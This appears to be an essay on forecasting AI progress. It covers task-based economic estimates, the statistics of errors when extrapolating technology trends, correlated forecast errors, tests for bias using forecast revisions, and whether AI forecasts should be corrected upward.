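Erdil's main example is an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu of what AI would add to the economy in ten years. In that estimate, about 20% of tasks, weighted by wages, were exposed to language models, and automation would pay for itself in 23% of those, which leaves 4.6% of tasks. Erdil puts the saving at about 15% of each task's cost, which raises productivity on those tasks by about 18%. The total gain is 4.6% × 18%, or about 0.8%, close to Acemoglu's 0.7%. Erdil considers this reasonable for a technology that is just a better version of the language models of the time. But if AI came to do half of all tasks with the same savings, the gain would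 be about 9%. Even a perfect compute forecast wouldn't distinguish between these two outcomes, because the calculation fixes the list of tasks in advance.

People have made this mistake with several generations of AI. In 2013, Frey and Osborne estimated which jobs computers could take over. They expected computers to do well where programmers could specify every rule, but deep learning then succeeded at tasks for which nobody could write the rules. Later writers described AI as a cheap way to make predictions, shortly before it began generating images and text.

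For tasks that AI can't yet do, Erdil would start from the human brain, which shows that a system with a known amount of computation can do them. He assumes that finding suitable algorithms will take between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁵ FLOP in total, with every power of ten equally likely. If developers' total compute use to date grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover 3 of those 15 powers of ten, which gives a 20% chance of success. He halves this to 10% to allow for the possibility that the model is wrong, then says the real chance should be significantly higher because developers can make up for worse algorithms with more compute. This method gives some probability to abilities AI has not yet shown, but the range is too wide to help much in predicting which tasks will come first, or when. For the next year or two, a trend line is more useful wherever one exists.

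One reply to Erdil is that broad indices partly capture the missing tasks. A benchmark on which models score almost nothing may be at the left end of its S-curve. Suppose such a benchmark has a difficulty of 186 on the ECI scale and a steepness of 0.2 per point. A model at 166 scores 2% on it. If the index keeps rising by 14 points a year, the best score will be 23% in one year and 83% in two. Forecasters could hardly predict this rise from the benchmark's own past scores, but they could predict it from the index. The same reasoning applies to time horizons, since extending the trend means predicting success on tasks longer than any models can do now.

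This works only if at least a few models have solved something on the benchmark. When every model scores zero, forecasters can tell that the task is hard but not whether its difficulty is 190 or 290. An index also leaves out whatever nobody has built a test for. When Erdil wrote, there were no good benchmarks for robotics or remote office work.

A new training method can also surprise forecasters who extrapolate a broad index. OpenAI went from GPT-4o's score of 127 to o3's 149 in eleven months, a gain that would have taken nearly four years at the 6 points a year that non-reasoning models were gaining.

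## How large errors should be, and how to test for remaining bias

Forecasters who start from current figures and choose a sensible growth rate will still make errors, because trends fluctuate. To tell whether an error is ordinary or a sign of bias, we need to know how far off good extrapolations usually are. Researchers have measured this for technologies with much longer records than AI's, including transistors and beer.

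### How far off extrapolations of other technologies have been

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, including solar panels, DNA sequencing, milk and many chemicals. They dropped 13 whose costs hadn't clearly fallen. For each past year, they forecast the later costs of the other 53 using only the six years of data up to that year. This produced 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead.

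They model each technology as a random walk with drift. Every year, the logarithm of the cost changes by a constant g plus a random shock n, whose standard deviation is σ. The shocks are permanent, so after an unusually good year the cost doesn't drift back to its old trend line but continues from its new level. A forecaster should therefore start from the latest value and add the average past change, ĝ, for each year ahead. After h years,

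log error = (g − ĝ) × h + (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_h).

This is the earlier error formula with the chance term written out as a sum of yearly shocks. If the shocks are independent, their sum has variance σ²h. The estimate ĝ averages m past changes, so its variance is σ²/m, and extending it over h years multiplies that by h². Adding the two parts gives

variance of log error = σ² × (h + h²/m).

The h term would remain even if the forecaster knew the true growth rate. The h²/m term comes from estimating that rate, and it becomes the larger term once the forecast horizon is longer than the period the data cover.

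Suppose σ = 0.3, which is close to what Farmer and Lafond found for hard drives, and a forecast three years ahead is based on six past changes. The variance is 0.3² × (3 + 9/6) = 0.405, so the standard deviation is 0.64, and e^0.64 is about 1.9. If the forecast is 1,000, the outcome should fall between about 530 and 1,900 roughly two-thirds of the time.

The realistic range is wider, partly because the forecaster also has to estimate σ from the same six changes. This multiplies the variance by (m − 1)/(m − 3) and widens the range to 2.3-fold either way. The shocks also aren't quite independent, since one good year tends to follow another. When Farmer and Lafond ignored this, their formula predicted squared errors only about half as large as the real ones. With the correlation that best matched their data, the range in the example becomes about 2.8-fold.

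Extrapolations up to 11 years ahead showed no significant bias in either direction. At longer horizons, progress was slightly slower than extrapolated. The sample was chosen using each technology's full history, so technologies that stopped improving were more likely to be dropped. That should have made the extrapolations appear to underestimate progress, but it didn't.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, had earlier tested six forecasting formulas on 62 technologies from much the same database. Their fitted errors imply a typical miss of about 15% three years ahead and a factor of 1.5 ten years ahead. These errors are much smaller than those in the example because most of the technologies improved slowly and smoothly, often with a σ of 0.1 or less. Error size varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.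 One formula, which combined time with production volume, fit past data well but forecast so poorly that Nagy and colleagues left it out of the final comparison.

### How noisy are AI's trends?

Technologies that improved faster also fluctuated more. Farmer and Lafond suggest that this may reflect a trade-off between risk and return, or that rapid improvement magnifies fluctuations.

| Technology | Yearly fall in cost | σ |
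|---|---|---|
| Milk | 2% | 0.02 |
| Solar panels | 10% | 0.15 |
| Hard drives | 44% | 0.32 |
| DNA sequencing | 57% | 0.83 |

DNA sequencing improved fastest, at the equivalent of 2.3x a year. Training compute has grown 5x a year, so AI is well outside the range of these data. Farmer and Lafond fitted two curves relating σ to the rate of improvement. Extending them to 4x a year gives a σ of 0.64 on one curve and 1.07 on the other.

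These values greatly change how surprising the miss is in the earlier example, where growth of 6x a year instead of 4x made the extrapolator's two-year forecast too low by a factor of 2.25. With σ at 0.3 and six past changes, the forecast has about a 5% chance of being too low by at least that much. If σ is 0.64 instead, the normal range is 2.8-fold either way, so a 2.25-fold miss is unremarkable.

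Forecasters can estimate σ directly for each series by taking the standard deviation of its yearly changes in logs. Training compute is probably steadier than the two curves imply, since it has stayed close to a straight line for over a decade. METR's time horizon is less steady. When its doubling time fell from seven months to four, its yearly growth rose from 3.3x to 8x, a difference of 0.9 in logs. That would be three standard deviations if σ were 0.3, so 0.3 looks too small for this series.

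A wide forecast range also includes the possibility that progress stops. Farmer and Lafond's central forecast was that solar panels would keep getting about 10% cheaper each year after 2013, but they gave a probability of about 5% that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

### Why a run of low forecasts doesn't prove bias

Suppose ten forecasts about AI resolve in the same year, and all ten are too low. If each was equally likely to be too high or too low, and the errors were independent, this would happen once in 1,024 times. But revenue, benchmark scores and time horizons all depend on how good that year's models are. If shared luck matters as much as each question's own luck, any two errors have a correlation of 0.5, and all ten forecasts will be too low one time in 11. (Picture eleven draws from the same distribution, one shared and ten separate. All ten forecasts are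 too low exactly when the shared draw is the highest of the eleven.)

Adding more questions about the same year hardly helps. When n errors all have correlation ρ with one another, they tell us as much about the average error as

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent errors would. With a correlation of 0.5, ten questions count as 1.8 and a hundred count as 1.98.

The AI Digest survey asked respondents to forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models during 2025. According to Epoch AI, the median respondent gave a 60% chance to a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. Under these forecasts, the chance of that was 12% if the ratings were independent and as much as 30% if they tended to rise together, so the result is mild evidence that the probabilities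 were too low.

Different forecasting methods can also make similar errors. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts that extend a trend in time with forecasts based on how much of a product manufacturers have made. In the vast majority of cases, both were wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount. So if two models both underestimated AI, the same event may have caused both errors.

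Skewed distributions can produce a run of low forecasts even when every outcome is independent. For example, an index might have an 85% chance of reaching 1,600 and a 15% chance of staying at 100 because investment collapses. Its mean is 1,375. Someone who always forecasts the mean in such cases has an average error of zero, but the outcome beats the forecast 85% of the time, so the chance of five low forecasts in a row is 44%.

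The ordinary random-walk model is skewed the other way. In the three-year example, the central forecast is a median, so half the outcomes should fall on each side. But the high outcomes are further from the median in absolute terms than the low ones, so the mean is about 22% higher than the median. Errors averaged in dollars or hours will therefore make these forecasts look too low, although they have no bias on a log scale. Analysts should measure errors on the scale the forecaster used and ask whether the forecast was meant as a mean or a median. If forecasters gave full distributions, a better check is whether outcomes fall above the median about half the time and above the 90th percentile about a tenth of the time.

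### Comparing a forecast with a plain extrapolation

One test for bias is to write down a simple trend forecast on the same date as the human one and later compare both with the outcome. The human forecaster's error then splits into two factors:

outcome ÷ forecast = (outcome ÷ extrapolation) × (extrapolation ÷ forecast).

Dividing the outcome by the extrapolation shows how far the trend missed, and dividing the extrapolation by the forecast shows how much accuracy the forecaster lost or gained by departing from the trend.

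| Case | Outcome ÷ forecast | Outcome ÷ extrapolation | Extrapolation ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglecter's forecast of 225, growth of 6x a year | 16 | 2.25 | 7.1 |
| AI company revenue, end of 2025 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Best MATH score, June 2022 | 4.0 | 5.2 | 0.8 |

The revenue forecasts fell short mainly because respondents assumed slower growth than the survey's own figures implied. On MATH, the forecasters did better than the trend, so the whole miss came from something extrapolation couldn't predict. A simple count of low forecasts would treat these two cases alike. (Both trend forecasts are reconstructions made with hindsight, so the exact ratios deserve some caution.)

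The test is fair only if the analyst chooses the trend rule before the outcome is known. For example, the LEAP experts' forecast for METR's 80% time horizon matched a seven-month doubling time but was about half what a four-month doubling time implied. An analyst who picks the doubling time afterward can make the experts look either unbiased or badly biased.

Epoch AI's six-month predictions, which it used to test its curves for acceleration, could serve as a benchmark for human forecasts made on the same dates. But the study's ECI forecasts begin in June 2024 and the study was published in April 2026, so there are only three half-year periods that don't overlap. Overlapping periods contain some of the same shocks, so counting them separately would overstate the evidence.

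### Do revisions keep going the same way?

People often forecast the same quantity several times, such as the top ECI score on December 31. Each revision should reflect only news that has arrived since the last one, so earlier revisions shouldn't predict later ones. *Forecasting Efficiency* (Nordhaus, 1987) tested this on forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. In 50 of 51 tests, successive revisions were positively correlated, so an upward revision made another one more likely.

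Forecast revisions become predictable when forecasters take in news too slowly. Say a new model justifies raising a year-end ECI forecast from 160 to 168, and no other relevant news arrives for several months. A forecaster who closes half the remaining gap each month will forecast 164, then 166, 167 and 167.5. Anyone who saw the first revision could have predicted that the rest would also be upward.

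Growth neglect produces a different pattern. The forecaster who assumes 1.5x growth for an index that grows 4x a year begins with a two-year forecast of 225 and raises it to 600 after one year. The outcome is 1,600, so the forecast rises by a factor of about 2.7 each time. If actual growth varies randomly from year to year, the size of one revision doesn't predict the size of the next, and the correlation between them is zero. The average revision is still well above zero, so a test for neglect should look at the average revision as well as the correlation.

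This test doesn't require knowing the outcome, so analysts can apply it today to forecasts about 2040. The best-known revisions to AI forecasts have moved in the same direction, toward earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues report that expert forecasts for AGI have moved from mid-century toward the near term over the past five years. In one survey of researchers, the date for full automation of labor moved from 2164 to 2116. But each survey has produced only a few revisions, all prompted by the same rapid improvement in language models, and a few revisions in the same direction can occur by chance.

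When each event has only a few forecasts, *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts* (1997) suggests pooling many events for a more powerful test. Pooling AI questions would also help, though less than if the questions were independent, because a single impressive model can lead people to revise all their forecasts at once.

### Do revisions predict the errors that remain?

Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2010), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, compare each revision with the error left after it. They fit the equation

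outcome − forecast = c + β × (forecast − previous forecast) + noise.

If β is zero, the latest revision does not help predict the remaining error. If β is positive, outcomes tend to lie further in the direction of the latest revision, so forecasters revised too little. If it is negative, they overreacted. In the ECI example, the first revision raises the forecast by 4 points and leaves it 4 points too low, the next raises it by 2 and leaves it 2 too low, and so on. Each remaining error equals the revision before it, so β is 1.

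In Coibion and Gorodnichenko's models, forecasters give new information a weight of 1/(1 + β), where a weight of 1 means they take it in fully. For professional forecasts of US inflation from 1969 to 2010, Coibion and Gorodnichenko estimate β at 1.23, with a standard error of 0.50. This implies a weight of about 0.45, so the average forecast took in less than half of the news immediately.

Individual forecasters may have been rational even if the slope is positive, because the equation uses a group's average forecast. Suppose each person sees a slightly different, unreliable report about AI progress and reasonably discounts it. Averaging the forecasts cancels out the errors in the reports but not the discounting, so the average moves too little. Professionals may also avoid large revisions to protect their reputations, which would produce a positive slope too. Coibion and Gorodnichenko found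 similar results for consumers and for inflation expectations inferred from financial markets, so reputation is unlikely to be the main explanation.

Steady growth neglect would mostly appear in c instead of β. Someone who always assumes 1.5x growth when the truth is 4x will be too low by a similar factor whatever the latest revision was. A forecaster would therefore correct a large c by assuming a higher growth rate, and a large β by reacting more strongly to news.

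### What AI forecasting data allow so far

Only the comparison with plain extrapolation is practical for AI now. The AI Digest survey for 2025, the 38 resolved questions from the 2022 tournament and several published scorecards provide dated forecasts with known outcomes. But they cover only a few years, and the outcomes of many questions within each year share the same causes.

There is hardly any suitable data for tests based on revisions. LEAP repeated a question for the first time in spring 2026, when 264 experts and superforecasters gave a second forecast of AI's impact by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the share of these experts who thought a "technology of the century" most likely rose from 38% to 53%. This gives only one revision per person, but testing whether revisions are correlated requires at least two. Relating revisions to errors also requires the outcome,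 which won't be known for another 14 years.

Even frequent short-term surveys would take time to provide enough data. Coibion and Gorodnichenko had about 165 quarterly surveys and still got a standard error of 0.50. With a tenth as many, the standard error would be about 1.6, larger than the slope they were trying to detect.

The size of the bias determines how long it takes to find. For one-year forecasts with σ at 0.3 and six past changes, the normal error is about 0.32 in logs. A lasting bias that makes forecasts too low by a factor of two (0.69 in logs) would stand out after a single year. A bias of 20% (0.18 in logs) would take

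(2 × 0.32 ÷ 0.18)² ≈ 13 years

to reach two standard errors. Existing records can therefore rule out a very large bias in extrapolation, but they can't distinguish a modest one from zero.

Forecasting groups could collect better data with little extra effort by asking the same year-end questions every month, recording a plain extrapolation each time, and including quantities that don't all depend on the best model. Coibion and Gorodnichenko warn that researchers who try enough variables will eventually find one that seems to predict errors. Analysts should therefore publish their choice of test before the questions resolve.

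### Correcting for the same growth twice

It is tempting to take the factor by which past forecasts were too low and multiply new forecasts by it. That works only if the new forecasts come from the same method. In the running example, the neglecter said 225 and the index reached 1,600, so the forecast was 7.1 times too low. An extrapolator who had already forecast 1,600 and then "corrected" it by this factor would say

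1,600 × 7.1 ≈ 11,400.

That forecast implies growth of 10.7x a year, when the trend was 4x. The factor of 7.1 is the ratio between two years of growth at 4x and two years at 1.5x, and the extrapolator had already accounted for that difference. Someone who had adjusted only partway, to 3x a year, would forecast 900 and need a correction factor of 1.8.

Forecasters are more likely to make this mistake when they update the slope of a trend. In the LEAP question, the record was 1.5 hours in April 2026. Doubling every seven months gives about 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and doubling every four months gives 6.4. A forecaster might switch to the faster rate because forecasts based on the older one had been too low, and then nearly double the result to 12 hours because "forecasts of time horizons always come in low". Reaching 12 hours would require a doubling every 2.8 months. Forecasters make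 the same mistake with dates when they replace the slow algorithmic progress in Cotra's 2020 model with a faster rate and then take off another ten years because the original model was too late.

To avoid this, a forecaster can rerun the current method on past data and use only the errors that method makes. If the method fits a line to models released since 2024, the relevant record is how well lines through then-recent models predicted the next ones, not the much worse record of people who expected AI to stand still.

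### The case for a small upward correction

Some extrapolations have also been too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviews forecasts of the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, but AI experts underestimated it too. In March 2025, Todd published his own estimates of where a "continuation of trend" would put AI's capabilities at the end of 2026. By October 2026, they had already proved too low.

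METR's seven-month doubling time also understated later progress, and Cotra says her January 2026 forecast of the time horizon did too. These errors aren't growth neglect, so correcting for them doesn't necessarily count the same growth twice.

Extrapolations may also be too low on average, because a straight line doesn't account for sudden gains from new training methods or for the possibility that AI is speeding up the research that produces better AI.

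How much to correct depends on how much data there is and how large a lasting bias seems plausible beforehand. A standard approach multiplies the average past error by the weight

b² ÷ (b² + s²/n),

where n is the number of separate years, s is the normal one-year error and b is the typical size of bias the forecaster considers plausible. Farmer and Lafond's results are a good reason to start from an expected bias of zero. Suppose one-year extrapolations were too low by an average factor of 1.3 over three years, and s is 0.32. If b is 0.1, the weight is 22% and the correction is 6%. If b is 0.2, the weight is 53% and the correction is 15%. A plain one-year forecast of 400 would become 424 or 460, not 520.

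### The case against correcting at all

A trend line fitted to recent models may already include the upward correction, because most of the evidence for that correction comes from the speedup after 2024. A forecaster who still uses METR's full history since 2019 has reason to adjust upward, but one who uses the last two years would count the speedup twice by doing the same. The ECI has risen fairly steadily since late 2024, and forecasts that extended that line without adjustment have done well.

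Forecasts that assumed trends would accelerate have been too high. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the *AI 2027* scenario, which they had helped write, with what happened. They estimated that quantitative measures were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace, and later raised this to about 75%. At 75%, a year of progress in the scenario takes 16 months. Raising their forecasts further because other people's had been too low would have made their errors larger.

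Biases also change. *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?* reports that the errors vary, and attributes this to unforeseeable changes in the economy. Coibion and Gorodnichenko found that professionals reacted slowly to ordinary news but took in the shock of September 11, 2001 almost fully. AI forecasters may likewise react faster now than before ChatGPT, when fewer of them were watching the trends. Correcting even a real bias may improve forecasts only a little. Coibion and Gorodnichenko cite an estimate that adjusting average economic forecasts for under-reaction would have reduced their squared error by only about 5% between 2007 and 2009.

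A correction for one kind of question may be wrong for another. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants in the 2022 tournament underestimated progress in AI and overestimated it in climate technology. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that forecasters earned their good records on AI largely by extrapolating straight lines on log graphs. Politics, the economy and culture now shape AI's course more than they did, and those forecasters have done much worse on such subjects. For instance, Kokotajlo's earlier essay *What 2026 Looks Like* came close on the size of 2024's largest training run, but most of its political and cultural forecasts failed. A correction learned from benchmark scores is little help in predicting how quickly companies will adopt AI or whether governments will restrict it.

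The case for correcting is therefore strongest for short-term capability forecasts based on a long average, and weak for forecasts that already use the recent, faster rate. A forecaster who uses the recent rate but worries about another breakthrough like reasoning models can raise the 90th percentile and leave the median on the trend.
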